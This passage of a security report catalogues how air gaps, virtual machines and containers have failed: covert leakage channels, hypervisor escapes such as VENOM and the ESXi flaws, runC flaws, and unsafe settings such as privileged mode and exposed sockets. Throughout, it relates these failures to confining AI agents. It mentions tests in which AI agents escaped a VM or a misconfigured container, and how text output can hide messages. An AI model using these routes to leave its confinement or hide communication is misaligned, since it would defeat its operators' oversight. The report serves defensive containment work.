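Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel produced many of the demonstrations that a computer can leak data without a removable drive or a cable. These attacks require malicious software on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby, usually an infected phone or computer in the same room, or a camera with a clear view.

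Four of the group's demonstrations show roughly how fast data can leak through sound (Fansmitter, 2016), light (LED-it-GO, 2017), heat (BitWhisper, 2015) and radio (RAMBO, 2024). The times below are based on the highest speed the researchers reported for each, so a leak would take longer in practice.

| Channel | Where the receiver must be | Highest speed | Time to leak a 256-bit encryption key | Time to leak a one-megabyte file |
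|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (Fansmitter) | Within about 8 metres | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | About a year |
| Light (LED-it-GO) | In view of the computer's indicator light | 4,000 bits a second | Under a second | 33 minutes |
| Heat (BitWhisper) | Within about 40 centimetres | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 114 years |
| Radio (RAMBO) | Within a few metres | 1,000 bits a second | Under a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |

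The slow channels are useless for copying documents but could still leak a password or key, which may be more valuable. An ordinary USB drive can copy a one-megabyte file in well under a second and hold many thousands of them. This speed and capacity probably explain why real attackers have preferred USB drives.

In 2021 ESET found that none of the 17 frameworks was known or suspected to have used such a channel. It knew of alleged sightings elsewhere, but nobody had publicly analysed and disclosed one. The finding appears to hold in late 2026. GoldenJackal and APT37 both relied on removable drives, and newer leakage channels have come from laboratories. The latest, SPECTER, leaks data through USB power controls and small changes in how a phone charges (Ahmed, 2026, *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*). It too works only on a computer an attacker has already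 compromised. A leak by sound or radio would leave little for an investigator to find, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

Physical leakage is classed as a design flaw because the computer would give off the same signals even if it were fully patched and correctly configured. Preventing it requires shielding or distance. An AI agent already runs code on the isolated machine, so it would not have to infect it first. The agent would still need a receiver, which an operator can control by keeping phones and other computers out of the room.

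### Whether the transfer route is part of the design

Security specialists often say that air gaps fail because people misuse them. The documented cases support this only in part.

| Case | Cause | Group |
|---|---|---|
| agent.btz, US military, 2008 | Autorun left on (misconfiguration) | Operation |
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2010 | Unknown flaw in Windows (implementation flaw) | Making |
| GoldenJackal, embassy in Belarus, from 2019 | Programs allowed to run from drives (misconfiguration), if the victim had no need of this | Probably operation |
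| GoldenJackal, EU government organisation, 2022–2024 | The same | Probably operation |
| Japanese army, 2024–2025 | Banned drives and skipped checks (probably drift) | Operation |
| Undocumented industrial connections | Misconfiguration or drift | Operation |

The main objection to blaming operators is that they have to transfer data. The American who plugged in the infected drive was moving files between networks, and Japan's army allows portable drives on its closed network for the same purpose. ESET accepts that some organisations can't remove all their USB ports. On this view, the drives are part of the system's design, and an attack that arrives on one exploits that design.

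The US ban on thumb drives, which lasted 15 months, is a good test of how much an operator can do without them. Other media stayed in use during the ban, because people who need to move data will find something to move it on. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* points out that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, came under suspicion of copying entire databases to removable media despite the ban. (A court martial convicted Manning in 2013.) The Register's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (2026), an account of how infected drives came to be used in planning missions in Afghanistan, also mentions CDs.

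The objection is right that a route has to exist, and attackers choose USB drives because people need to transfer data. But ordinary worms got through because the drives were handled poorly. In most of these cases something was not working as specified, so they don't meet the test for a design flaw. The Japanese army's rules allowed only officially purchased drives that staff had checked for viruses, and following them would very likely have kept out an old, self-copying worm. The US military could have turned off autorun and kept using its drives.

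A better version of the objection concerns how operators enforce the rules. Anderson's panel wanted a checking mechanism that the system always invokes. A virus check that depends on a tired soldier remembering it during an earthquake falls well short of that. The army could have set its isolated computers to reject any drive that a scanning station had not approved, so that a drive simply wouldn't work if someone forgot to check it. The infection still counts as an operational failure, because the specified checks would have stopped it. But a procedure's failure is more predictable the more it relies on people following it every time, and the designer shares responsibility for that.

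Operators could also have made theft much harder by letting USB drives in but never out. By ESET's definition, all 17 frameworks had to get data back out, and all of them used USB drives to do it. The malware could still have done damage inside, as Stuxnet did. But most isolated networks have to produce some output. An AI agent's work is of no use until someone outside receives it, so the operator can't close the outward route and can only restrict what goes through it, for example by allowing short plain-text results and no programs. The confinement problem remains even then, because plain text can carry a hidden message.

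## How virtual machines were escaped

A guest constantly sends requests to its hypervisor, so malicious software can escape a VM without anyone carrying it out, whereas most malicious software needed somebody to carry it across an air gap. Most publicly known VM escapes exploited mistakes in the code that handles a guest's requests, so implementation flaws are far more prominent among them than among air-gap failures. Researchers have published hundreds of hypervisor flaws, but there is public evidence of attackers using only a few.

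### Where a guest touches the hypervisor

A guest runs most of its instructions directly on the processor. Some instructions could affect the whole machine, so the processor stops the guest when it reaches one and hands control to the hypervisor, which carries out a safe version. A guest can also request a service from the hypervisor through a hypercall, the counterpart of a program's system call. In some setups, the hypervisor must keep its own copy of the tables that map the guest's memory to real memory, and update it whenever the guest changes the original. A mistake in the copy can give the guest access to memory that belongs to the hypervisor or to another guest.

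Imitating devices takes a lot of code. On Linux, that code is usually in QEMU, a program that works alongside KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers* (Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee, 2013) explains that this code is risky because QEMU can imitate several models of each kind of device and is written in a language that lets a small mistake do a lot of damage. By contrast, the code that handles privileged instructions works with small fields of fixed size, so a mistake there rarely does more than crash the guest or the host.

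Hypervisors also offer convenience features, such as shared folders and fast message channels between guest and host. These features exist to carry data across the boundary, so an operator who wants to contain a program should usually turn them off. Management software is exposed too, but attackers typically reach it over the network rather than from inside a guest.

### Escapes through a display and a floppy drive

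In 2009 Kostya Kortchinsky, a researcher at the security company Immunity, showed that a guest could break out through the virtual display in VMware's products. NVD's *CVE-2009-1244 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists both desktop products and the server hypervisors ESX and ESXi as affected. VMware released a patch in April. Immunity then added a working exploit, Cloudburst, to Canvas, its commercial security-testing tool, according to Dark Reading's *'Cloudburst' memory-corruption exploit released with Immunity's new version of Canvas*. Anyone with Canvas could then try the escape on an unpatched machine.

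In May 2015, the security company CrowdStrike announced VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller. The controller did not always check that a guest's commands fitted into the memory set aside for them. It had been part of QEMU since 2004, according to Silicon UK's *Venom Virtualisation Vulnerability Could Impact Cloud, Data Centre Security*.

VENOM was a flaw in the virtual floppy disk controller. Hardly anyone needed a floppy drive in 2015, but guests could reach the controller even if they had not been given a drive (Matousek 2015, *VENOM, don't get bitten*). On many platforms, an unrelated bug kept the controller running even after an administrator had disabled it (eWEEK, *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk*). Removing the drive gave no protection, so VENOM was an implementation flaw and not a misconfiguration.

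VENOM may never have been used in an attack. Matousek, who worked on security at the software company Red Hat, thought an attacker could use it to run code on the host, but had not seen anyone do so. OpenCVE's *CVE-2015-3456* (2015) shows that it is not on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Early patching may have helped prevent attacks. In *VENOM Vulnerability*, CrowdStrike says that vendors thanked it for getting millions of VMs patched before the announcement, though this is the company's account of its own work.

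In *Hardening Hypervisors Against VENOM-Style Attacks*, Tamas Lengyel, a contributor to the open-source hypervisor Xen, argues that the root cause was device imitation itself, which is so complex that programmers will keep making mistakes in it. He recommends an existing Xen option that moves each guest's copy of QEMU into a small VM of its own, so an attacker who breaks into QEMU gains no more power than before. The option uses extra memory, so a cloud company can sell fewer VMs on each server. It also works best if every customer on the server has it, because it mostly protects customers from their neighbours. Cloud companies therefore had little reason to turn it on by default. Rasmussen described the same kind of cost pressure, but here it kept a protection from being adopted at all.

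### The VMware ESXi flaws

On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed three flaws in ESXi that attackers were already using. ESXi runs directly on a server's hardware, and many companies keep most of their servers on it as VMs. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) gives the severity and effect of each flaw:

| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22224, in a channel for messages between guest and host | 9.3 | An administrator of a guest can run code in the host process that runs that VM |
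| CVE-2025-22225, in ESXi itself | 8.2 | An attacker who controls that process can write to the hypervisor's kernel |
| CVE-2025-22226, in the shared-folder feature | 7.1 | An administrator of a guest can read memory from that process |

Two of the three vulnerabilities were in features for moving data between guest and host. According to the security company Rapid7 (2025), an attacker could apparently combine all three to get from a guest into the hypervisor. Broadcom offered no workaround, so operators had to install the patch.

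Attackers were still using the flaws nine months later. *The Great VM Escape*, by the security company Huntress, describes an intrusion it observed in December 2025. The intruders probably got in through a SonicWall remote-access VPN. They then used an administrator's account to reach the network's main Windows server and deployed a toolkit for escaping ESXi virtual machines.

The toolkit seems to predate the disclosure. According to SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026), timestamps in its files suggest that somebody built the exploit in February 2024 and one of the supporting tools in November 2023. The toolkit supports 155 builds of ESXi. A folder name in Chinese translates as "All version escape - delivery", which may mean the developer made it for a customer. Timestamps can be faked, and they don't show when anyone first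 used the toolkit, but Broadcom's statement confirms that some attacks came before the patch.

The attacks before 4 March 2025 were failures of making, because operators had neither a patch nor a workaround. An escape through the same flaws in December would be a failure of operation, because it would have required both the implementation flaws and the operator's delay in patching them. Some versions the toolkit targets are so old that VMware no longer patches them. An escape from one of those would also be a failure of operation, because the operator could have moved to a version that VMware still patches.

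An outside attacker must gain administrator access to a guest virtual machine before exploiting these flaws, but an AI agent may have that access from the start.

### Flaws in KVM itself

Three escapes that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published in the summer of 2026 exploited flaws in KVM rather than in device imitation, so even a perfect version of QEMU would not have prevented them. *ITScape* (Kim, 2026) describes the first publicly known escape from KVM on Arm processors. Januscape followed in July and Zapscape in August, and both exploited flaws in the code that tracks guests' memory on Intel and AMD processors.

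Zapscape arose because KVM checked that a set of memory tables was still valid, then freed some memory, which could invalidate the tables, and carried on without checking again. Broadcom classifies the most severe of the ESXi flaws as the same general kind of mistake, a gap between checking something and using it. Such a gap is hard to find by testing because the code works correctly unless something changes between the check and the use.

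Zapscape works only if the guest's user controls the guest's kernel and the host allows nested virtualization, which lets guests run their own VMs (The Hacker News, 2026). Operators who don't need nested virtualization can remove this risk by turning it off. If an operator left it on needlessly and a guest escaped this way, misconfiguration would be one of the causes.

The flaw affects Linux versions from 5.9, which came out in October 2020, so it went unfixed for almost six years. Kim reported it on 11 July 2026, and the kernel's developers merged a fix ten days later. Kim announced the flaw on 6 August and released a demonstration that takes control of a test host. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, still listed the kernels in three of its releases as vulnerable that day, so operators using those releases were exposed even if they installed every update at once. Kim said that the demonstration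 would need adapting to work in a real cloud, and did not report any attacks.

Researchers were also still finding flaws in QEMU. In April 2026 the security company Calif published an escape it had found by pairing AI models with human experts (Ryan A., 2026, *QEMU and UTM Escape*).

### How many flaws are in device imitation

Two studies have sorted the published flaws in Xen and KVM by the part of the hypervisor at fault. Perez-Botero and colleagues searched four databases for every flaw on record up to 15 July 2012. They left out VMware, then the market leader, and Microsoft's Hyper-V because too little was public about how those products worked. *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data* (NIST IR 8221), by Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues (2019), used almost the same categories. It covered the flaws found by searching the US government's database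 for "Xen" and "KVM" in 2016 and 2017.

The table merges some of the smaller categories.

| Part of the hypervisor | Xen, to July 2012 | KVM, to July 2012 | Xen, 2016–2017 | KVM, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices and networking | 20 | 15 | 24 | 4 |
| Memory management | 4 | 2 | 34 | 5 |
| Virtual processors | 6 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Privileged instructions and hypercalls | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Interrupts and timers | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
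| Management software and add-ons | 21 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 38 | 83 | 20 |

In the earlier study, device emulation accounted for 33.9 per cent of Xen's flaws and 39.5 per cent of KVM's. In the later study, it accounted for 29 per cent of Xen's and 20 per cent of KVM's. The 20 per cent figure is based on only four flaws and is probably too low, because a search for "KVM" misses any entry that mentions only QEMU.

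By 2016–2017, more flaws were being found in memory management than in devices, mainly because of Xen. Chandramouli and colleagues blame the complicated code that Xen used to manage memory for guests with specially modified operating systems. When they tested two of Xen's memory flaws in a laboratory, the attacking guest both times took control of the privileged VM that manages all the others and opened a web browser inside a neighbouring guest. The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look, so it may have risen because Xen's memory code was studied more closely rather than because the code got worse.

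Many of the flaws would not have let an attacker escape the virtual machine. In the NIST data, denial of service, such as crashing the host, made up 44 per cent of the recorded effects for Xen and 63 per cent for KVM. Gaining extra privileges made up 30 per cent for Xen and 11 per cent for KVM, and running arbitrary code made up 7 per cent for each. However, a guest could trigger most of the flaws in the earlier study, 42 of 59 in Xen and 25 of 38 in KVM, and more than half of those needed no special privileges inside the guest.

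Neither study counts flaws by cause, but Perez-Botero and colleagues recommend checking input thoroughly, initialising data structures completely and clearing sensitive data afterwards, which suggests that many of the flaws were ordinary coding errors. Their source would have omitted most operator mistakes anyway.

### Leaks through the shared processor

The clearest design flaw in ordinary VMs is that the guest and hypervisor share a processor. In August 2018, researchers and Intel disclosed the Foreshadow vulnerability, which Intel calls L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF). It affected many Intel processors and let a guest read data from a processor core's L1 cache, even if the data belonged to the hypervisor or another guest. The processor blocked the read, but only after briefly using the data and leaving traces that the guest could measure.

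Hypervisor developers responded by clearing the cache before returning control to a guest. That was not enough on processors that run two threads at once on each core, because both threads use the same cache. Operators of those machines had to either limit each core to one thread or stop guests that did not trust each other from sharing a core, and either choice could slow the machine down.

Seven years later, in September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, an attack that used a different shared part of the processor, the branch predictor, to make QEMU reveal its own memory to a guest. It affected every generation of AMD's Zen processors then on sale and some older Intel processors. On one AMD processor it leaked 32 bytes a second. At that speed, an attacker who had already found a 256-bit encryption key could read it in one second, but a one-megabyte file would take almost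 nine hours. Linux developers fixed the leak by clearing the predictor at the right moment.

Foreshadow was arguably an implementation flaw, since AMD's processors did not have it and Intel removed it from later models. VMScape is harder to explain that way because it affected both companies' processors after years of work on similar leaks. The hypervisor's code ran as written, and the attack worked with default settings. Each fix has closed one leak but left in place the arrangement that makes leaks possible.

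Mickens and colleagues propose ending this sharing by running the hypervisor on its own processor cores, with separate memory that the AI model's cores have no physical connection to. The hypervisor could also be simpler, since it would not have to manage a guest on the same core. But this would need new hardware, so for now the practical equivalent is to give a dangerous program a whole machine to itself.

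No publicly known attack has used Foreshadow or VMScape against a real victim. A guest could still escape if the leaked data included a password or key that works on the host.

### Virtual machines with few devices

One way to reduce the many flaws caused by device imitation is to imitate fewer devices. Perez-Botero and colleagues suggested in 2013 that developers maintain a small set of secure devices instead of many that do the same job. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, did so with Firecracker, software for running small VMs on KVM. Firecracker has 50,000 lines of code, 96 per cent fewer than QEMU, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work*. Its developers wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. They started from an existing program called crosvm and removed more than half of its code, according to *Lightweight Virtualization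 for Serverless Applications* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020).

Firecracker omits the floppy controller, the BIOS (the software that starts a conventional PC) and the PCI bus (which normally connects a PC's devices). This rules out flaws in those components, such as VENOM in the floppy controller. Firecracker's small size also brings it closer to Anderson's requirement that people should be able to analyse the whole mechanism. One server can start up to 150 Firecracker VMs a second, so an operator can give each task a new VM and discard it afterwards.

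The remaining devices are still exposed. Firecracker's guests use virtio, a set of simplified devices designed for VMs. In Xen, simplified devices accounted for 19 of the 24 device flaws that Chandramouli and colleagues counted. The share is high partly because most Xen systems used such devices. Xen's devices also differed from Firecracker's. Even so, the count is a reason not to assume that a device is safe because it is simple.

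Firecracker also relies on KVM, and therefore on the host's Linux kernel. Removing devices does not protect against flaws in KVM's own code, although Zapscape would still require nested virtualization. It also does not stop leaks through the processor. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* tested Firecracker against known attacks that exploit such leaks and found that Firecracker alone gave little protection.

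The smaller design did better in an early comparison. In a 2026 test covered by Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), an AI agent escaped from an ordinary VM but only managed to freeze a machine running Firecracker.

### Flaws published and flaws used

The two studies together count 200 flaws in Xen and KVM, but of the cases described here, only the ESXi flaws are publicly known to have been used in attacks.

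| Case | Where the fault was | Cause | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudburst, 2009 | Virtual display | Implementation flaw | None |
| VENOM, 2015 | Virtual floppy controller | Implementation flaw | None |
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Shared processor cache | Design flaw | None |
| ESXi, before the patch of March 2025 | Message channel, shared folders and hypervisor kernel | Implementation flaws | Yes, as zero-days |
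| ESXi, after the patch | The same | Implementation flaws and patch lag | Yes, including an intrusion in December 2025 |
| VMScape, 2025 | Shared branch predictor | Design flaw | None |
| ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape, 2026 | KVM itself | Implementation flaws | None |

One reason for the difference is that criminals often have easier options. The intruders in December 2025 had an administrator's account on the victim's network before they tried to escape from a VM. An AI agent confined to a VM has fewer alternatives, so the low number of attacks by people does not reliably indicate how often an agent would try to escape.

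Some attacks have probably gone unnoticed. Chandramouli and colleagues found in the laboratory that records collected inside the attacking VM lacked important details, and that an attacker could have altered or deleted them. Inspecting the VM's memory from outside worked better, but only while the attack was happening.

Slow patching contributed to the ESXi attacks, but how much is unknown because nobody has published a count of victims before and after the patch. On 8 January 2026, 310 days after the patch came out, more than 30,000 ESXi servers reachable from the internet might still have been vulnerable to the most severe of the three flaws, according to Shadowserver Foundation figures cited by SecurityWeek. That figure excludes servers that can't be reached from the internet, where a guest could exploit the flaw just as well. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns VMware ESXi Vulnerability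 Is Being Exploited in Ransomware Campaigns*, CISA has also warned that ransomware gangs are using one of the flaws, which the March 2025 patch fixes.

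## How containers failed: shared kernels and unsafe settings

A container is a set of restrictions that the host's kernel applies to processes, with no hypervisor around them. An operator can turn off each restriction with a setting. A program can therefore escape through a software flaw or because somebody removed a restriction, often just to make something work.

### The restrictions that make up a container

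*Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers* (Grattafiori, 2016) lists most of the restrictions in the table below. Root is the administrator's account on a Linux system.

| Restriction | What it does | What its absence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Give the container its own view of files, processes and network connections | The program can see the host's |
| Control groups | Limit memory and processor time | One container can starve the rest |
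| Reduced capabilities | Withhold many of the separate powers that make up root | Root inside the container can reconfigure the host |
| System-call filter | Blocks requests to the kernel that a container should not need | The program can reach more of the kernel's code, and any flaws in it |
| Mandatory access control (usually AppArmor or SELinux) | Limits which files a program may use, whatever its account | A mistake elsewhere has no backstop |
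| User namespaces | Treat the container's root as an ordinary user on the host | A program that escapes as root is root on the host too |

Turning off one of a container's restrictions rarely causes an error. The program inside works as well as before, or better, so nobody has a reason to notice.

Engineers have containers share a kernel because this is more efficient and convenient than giving each program its own, as VMs do. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (Sroor, Das and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 129 studies, gives the usual reasons: containers use fewer resources than VMs and have less overhead, and the same bundle runs in development, testing and production. Stripped-down VMs such as Firecracker now offer some of the same benefits.

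A correct kernel with the right settings would keep containers apart, so sharing a kernel is not in itself a design flaw under the scheme used here. However, sharing makes any flaw in the kernel more damaging.

Containers can also fail outside the kernel. *A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than 200 weaknesses in five layers: the hardware, the host's kernel, the engine and runtime that create containers, the orchestration software that manages them across many machines, and the application inside. Weaknesses in the application mostly help an outsider get into a container, so they matter less for an agent that starts inside one.

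Marchand and colleagues grouped their 18 escape tests by these layers, which don't correspond to causes. The eight tests in the engine and runtime layer include both coding mistakes and unsafe settings, so knowing where a container failed doesn't reveal whether its maker or its operator could have prevented the failure.

### Flaws in runC

Docker and Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running and managing containers, normally create them with a small program called runC. RunC is an attractive target because it usually has root privileges on the host while handling files that the container's author supplied.

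In February 2019 Aleksa Sarai, one of runC's maintainers, announced CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in every version of runC. According to Sarai (2019), a malicious container could overwrite the host's copy of runC and so run code on the host as root. The attack required someone to start a container from the attacker's image, or to run a command in a container the attacker had already altered. The default AppArmor rules did not block it, but correctly configured user namespaces did. Sarai planned to publish working exploit code seven days after the patch, but other people published their own within about two days, so operators had very little time to install the fix. LXC, another container system, had a similar flaw.

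In November 2023, Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk found four more flaws, which Snyk named Leaky Vessels. One was in runC, and the others were in Docker's software for building images. While starting a container, runC left open a reference to part of the host's file system, which a malicious container could use to escape. Sarai (2024), in *runc*, warned that user namespaces and SELinux would limit the damage but not prevent every escape.

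Software makers coordinated the response well. *Leaky Vessels* (Smith, 2024) reports that runC's maintainers sent patches to their security mailing list two weeks before the announcement on 31 January 2024, and that Amazon, Google and Ubuntu released updates that day. Operators still had to install the updates. Rashidi points out that sandboxes for AI agents inherit this kind of weakness when they are built on the same software.

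Three more runC flaws became public in November 2025. RunC is supposed to stop a container from writing to certain special files that control the host's kernel. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains that an attacker could get round this by interfering with files while runC was still setting up the container. Docker's default AppArmor rules would have blocked one of the flaws if an attacker used it alone, but another flaw let an attacker bypass AppArmor, so this extra layer was unreliable.

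Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces one of the three flaws to an incomplete fix from 2019. Sarai says the maintainers knew such an attack was possible, had discussed it at conferences as future work, and were still developing a fuller fix when researchers reported the flaw. Operators therefore had no fuller fix to install before the report. It was still an implementation flaw, because runC's design called for a restriction that its code failed to apply.

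Sarai calls the 2025 flaws "very easy-to-make" and reports that two other runtimes, youki and crun, had similar ones. An attacker could exploit them only by having a container started with special settings, which the instructions for building an image can include. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, therefore considers the risk much lower for operators who run only images they have checked (*runc container breakout vulnerabilities*, 2025). An agent confined to a running container would also have difficulty exploiting these flaws, but one with permission to build and start containers might not.

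Many of these mistakes let a component of the host leak into the container. *Investigating Escape Vulnerabilities in Container Runtimes*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, classified 28 runtime flaws, examined nine exploits that led to escapes, and found this kind of leak in all nine. A runtime has to handle the host and the container at once, so its developers have many chances to make this mistake.

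### NVIDIA's incomplete fix

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to NVIDIA's graphics processors, which most AI companies use to run their models. In September 2024 NVIDIA patched a flaw in it, CVE-2024-0132, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Incomplete patch in NVIDIA toolkit* (2025) attributes the flaw to a gap between checking something and using it, the same general kind of mistake as Zapscape in KVM. A malicious container could exploit the gap to reach the host.

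The patch did not fully close the gap. In February 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23359, which bypassed the first fix and worked against the toolkit's default configuration, according to TechNadu's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability Allows Full Access to Host System*. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also found that the September update had left systems open to container escape. An operator who installed that update on the day it came out would still have been exposed for about five months.

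In July 2025 the security company Wiz announced another flaw in the toolkit, also rated 9.0, that gave a malicious container root access to the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* attributes it to a "subtle misconfiguration" in how the toolkit handles certain start-up instructions. This report counts it as an implementation flaw because the mistake was NVIDIA's, not the operator's. Dataconomy reports Wiz's estimate that about 37 per cent of cloud environments were susceptible.

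NanoVMs' *Last year in container security* counts 16 container escapes disclosed between the start of 2025 and early February 2026. Eight were in runtimes and the rest in other software, such as orchestrators. NanoVMs sells a competing technology, so it has an interest in a high count, but the cases above also show that these flaws are not rare.

### Settings that remove the boundary

Three kinds of unsafe setting let a program out without any flaw in the software.

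The most drastic setting is privileged mode, which gives a container all of root's capabilities and access to the host's devices, and turns off several other protections. People use it when a container needs special hardware or has to run other containers, and sometimes just to get rid of a permission error.

Operators also share folders between the host and a container so that a program can read code or save results. If a shared folder holds the host's system files and the container can write to it, the program can change the host directly.

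The third mistake is to expose a management interface. Docker and similar software accept commands through a socket, a local connection point, and anyone who can use it can start a new container with any settings they like. The threat model for containerd, a program that Docker and Kubernetes use to manage containers, treats access to the socket as equivalent to root. It regards whatever authorised callers do with that access as "by design", so an operator who gives it to a container shouldn't expect a patch.

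Marchand and colleagues estimate that a security professional would need less than 30 minutes to escape through settings like these. The larger AI models they tested usually succeeded. They also say such settings are common in developer tools and quickly built agent prototypes.

### Tesla's open console

In February 2018 RedLock, a cloud security company, reported that intruders had got into Tesla's Kubernetes console, a web page for managing containers, which had no password. One group of containers exposed keys to Tesla's Amazon cloud account, which stored data that included vehicle telemetry.

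The intruders used Tesla's computers to mine cryptocurrency. To avoid notice, they kept processor use low and hid the address of their mining server behind Cloudflare, a service that relays web traffic. Tesla said it had fixed the problem within hours of learning about it. In its initial investigation, the company found no sign that the intruders had compromised customers' privacy or the safety of vehicles, and the impact seemed limited to test cars that its engineers used.

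The console gave the intruders at Tesla the operator's own powers, so they did not need to escape from a container and could have succeeded even if the kernel had enforced every restriction. A password on the console would have blocked this route. Storing the keys elsewhere would have protected the telemetry, and strict egress rules might have stopped the mining, but neither measure would have done both.

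This was an operational failure. RedLock did not establish when the console went online without a password, so the console could have been misconfigured from the start or through later drift.

### How common unsafe settings are

The largest recent sample is in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026). It covers 10,000 Kubernetes configuration files from public GitHub projects, 1,000 for each year from 2015 to 2024. Three scanning tools found 14,375 misconfigurations in these files, not counting duplicates.

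Most of these would not help anyone escape. About 60 per cent were of low severity, 38 per cent medium and 1.5 per cent high. Many of the milder ones concern reliability, such as a missing health check. About 220 were of high severity, including privileged containers and unsafe host folders, so at most 2.2 per cent of the files had one. That rate is low for a single file, but a company may have hundreds. Public files also include examples and abandoned projects that nobody ever ran, so the rate in working systems could be higher or lower.

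Developers also tend to leave unsafe settings in place. Ghorab and colleagues compared early and stable versions of 73 packaged applications and found that developers had fixed only 72 of the 336 original misconfigurations and introduced 21 new ones. They had fixed 55 per cent of resource and health-check problems, but only 16 per cent of access and privilege problems. A likely reason is that a program crashes without enough memory but runs normally with too many permissions.

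Network settings have a similar problem. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro et al., 2025) examined 287 open-source applications from six organisations and found 634 network misconfigurations. By default, Kubernetes lets containers contact each other anywhere in a cluster, the group of machines it manages. In Concourse, a tool for building and testing software, this exposed control channels that should have been private. The researchers were able to start containers of their choice and edit running jobs.

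Surveys of staff are less consistent. Bufalino and colleagues cite a survey by the software company Red Hat of 600 IT professionals, 89 per cent of whom had experienced at least one security incident. BellSoft's *Container Security Issues Continue to Befuddle Software Developers* (2026) announced a survey of 427 professionals at a 2025 developer conference. Only 23 per cent of them had experienced an incident in the previous year, according to Cloud Native Now's *Survey Surfaces Raft of Container Security Challenges*, though 62 per cent named human error as the main source of vulnerabilities. The surveys asked different people different questions, and both companies sell container products, so their figures are weaker evidence than the configuration files, which researchers could inspect for themselves.

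### Who is responsible for an unsafe setting

There is a good case for blaming operators when they override a safe default. Docker starts containers in privileged mode only when someone asks for it, and Tesla could have put a password on its console without losing anything it needed. Privileged mode and the missing password both meet the test for a misconfiguration.

Often, though, the unsafe setting is the default. Docker, for example, leaves user namespaces off unless the operator enables them. *Towards Improving Container Security* tested them against nine escape exploits, and they stopped seven. They would also have blocked attacks using the 2019 runC flaw and at least two of the three runC flaws from 2025. Most operators who were vulnerable to those flaws had probably just kept Docker's default rather than deciding against user namespaces.

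Container developers disagree about whether escapes from containers without user namespaces are security flaws. According to Sarai, LXC's maintainers don't treat them as flaws because they consider any such container fundamentally insecure, while runC's maintainers issue patches for them. A similar escape can therefore be classed as an operator's mistake in one project and a software flaw in another, which is a reason to be careful with any statistic that separates the two.

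Operators often install applications as packages with ready-made configurations, so many settings come from other organisations rather than from the operator or the maker of the container software. *KubeFence* (2025) cites research that found insecure defaults in such packages. Bufalino and colleagues say that administrators, rather than an application's developers, typically cause misconfigurations, but the 634 they found were in published packages. Anyone who installed one unchanged would have inherited its mistakes. The operator could have checked, but the publisher was in a much better position to fix the problem once for everyone.

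A safe setting can also break normal work. Sarai notes that a custom AppArmor profile could block attacks on one of the 2025 runC flaws but might break ordinary containers. The patches also broke a developer tool that shared the host's device files with its container, and *USN-7851-2* (2025) corrected problems that Ubuntu's own update had introduced 20 days earlier. After a security update breaks a working system, its operator may well wait longer to install the next one.

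Agent software makes this conflict worse. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The review found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. Many people will choose unrestricted access if the alternative is to click "approve" all day. If the software offers no option in between, its design is mainly at fault.

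Most of these failures were therefore misconfigurations, but better training for operators might not have prevented them. A secure default protects everyone who never looks at the setting. CNCF reports that two industry groups are working on standard configurations that are secure by default, though the work was still unfinished in November 2025.

### Flaws and settings in real compromises

Public evidence suggests that unsafe settings cause more real compromises than runtime flaws do. Bufalino and colleagues cite several industry reports that list misconfiguration as a primary cause of attacks on Kubernetes, and Tesla is a documented victim. Known attacks through the runtime flaws are much harder to find. Snyk checked frequently used public build files for signs of Leaky Vessels and found none, although Smith says the check was not exhaustive. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes a CISA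 assessment that lists no exploitation of the July 2025 NVIDIA flaw, but CISA made it within days of the disclosure.

Part of the difference is that criminals scanning the internet can find an open console immediately, but they can't use a flaw in runC until they control a container or persuade someone to run their image. An escape is also harder for outsiders to confirm than a web page without a password, so published cases probably undercount attacks through software flaws.

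An open console matters only if the agent's network can reach it. But because the agent starts inside the container, it can immediately use any privileged mode, writable host folders or management sockets the container has. An operator can check these settings before the agent runs, unlike flaws that are still unknown.

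## What tests show about agents and sandboxes

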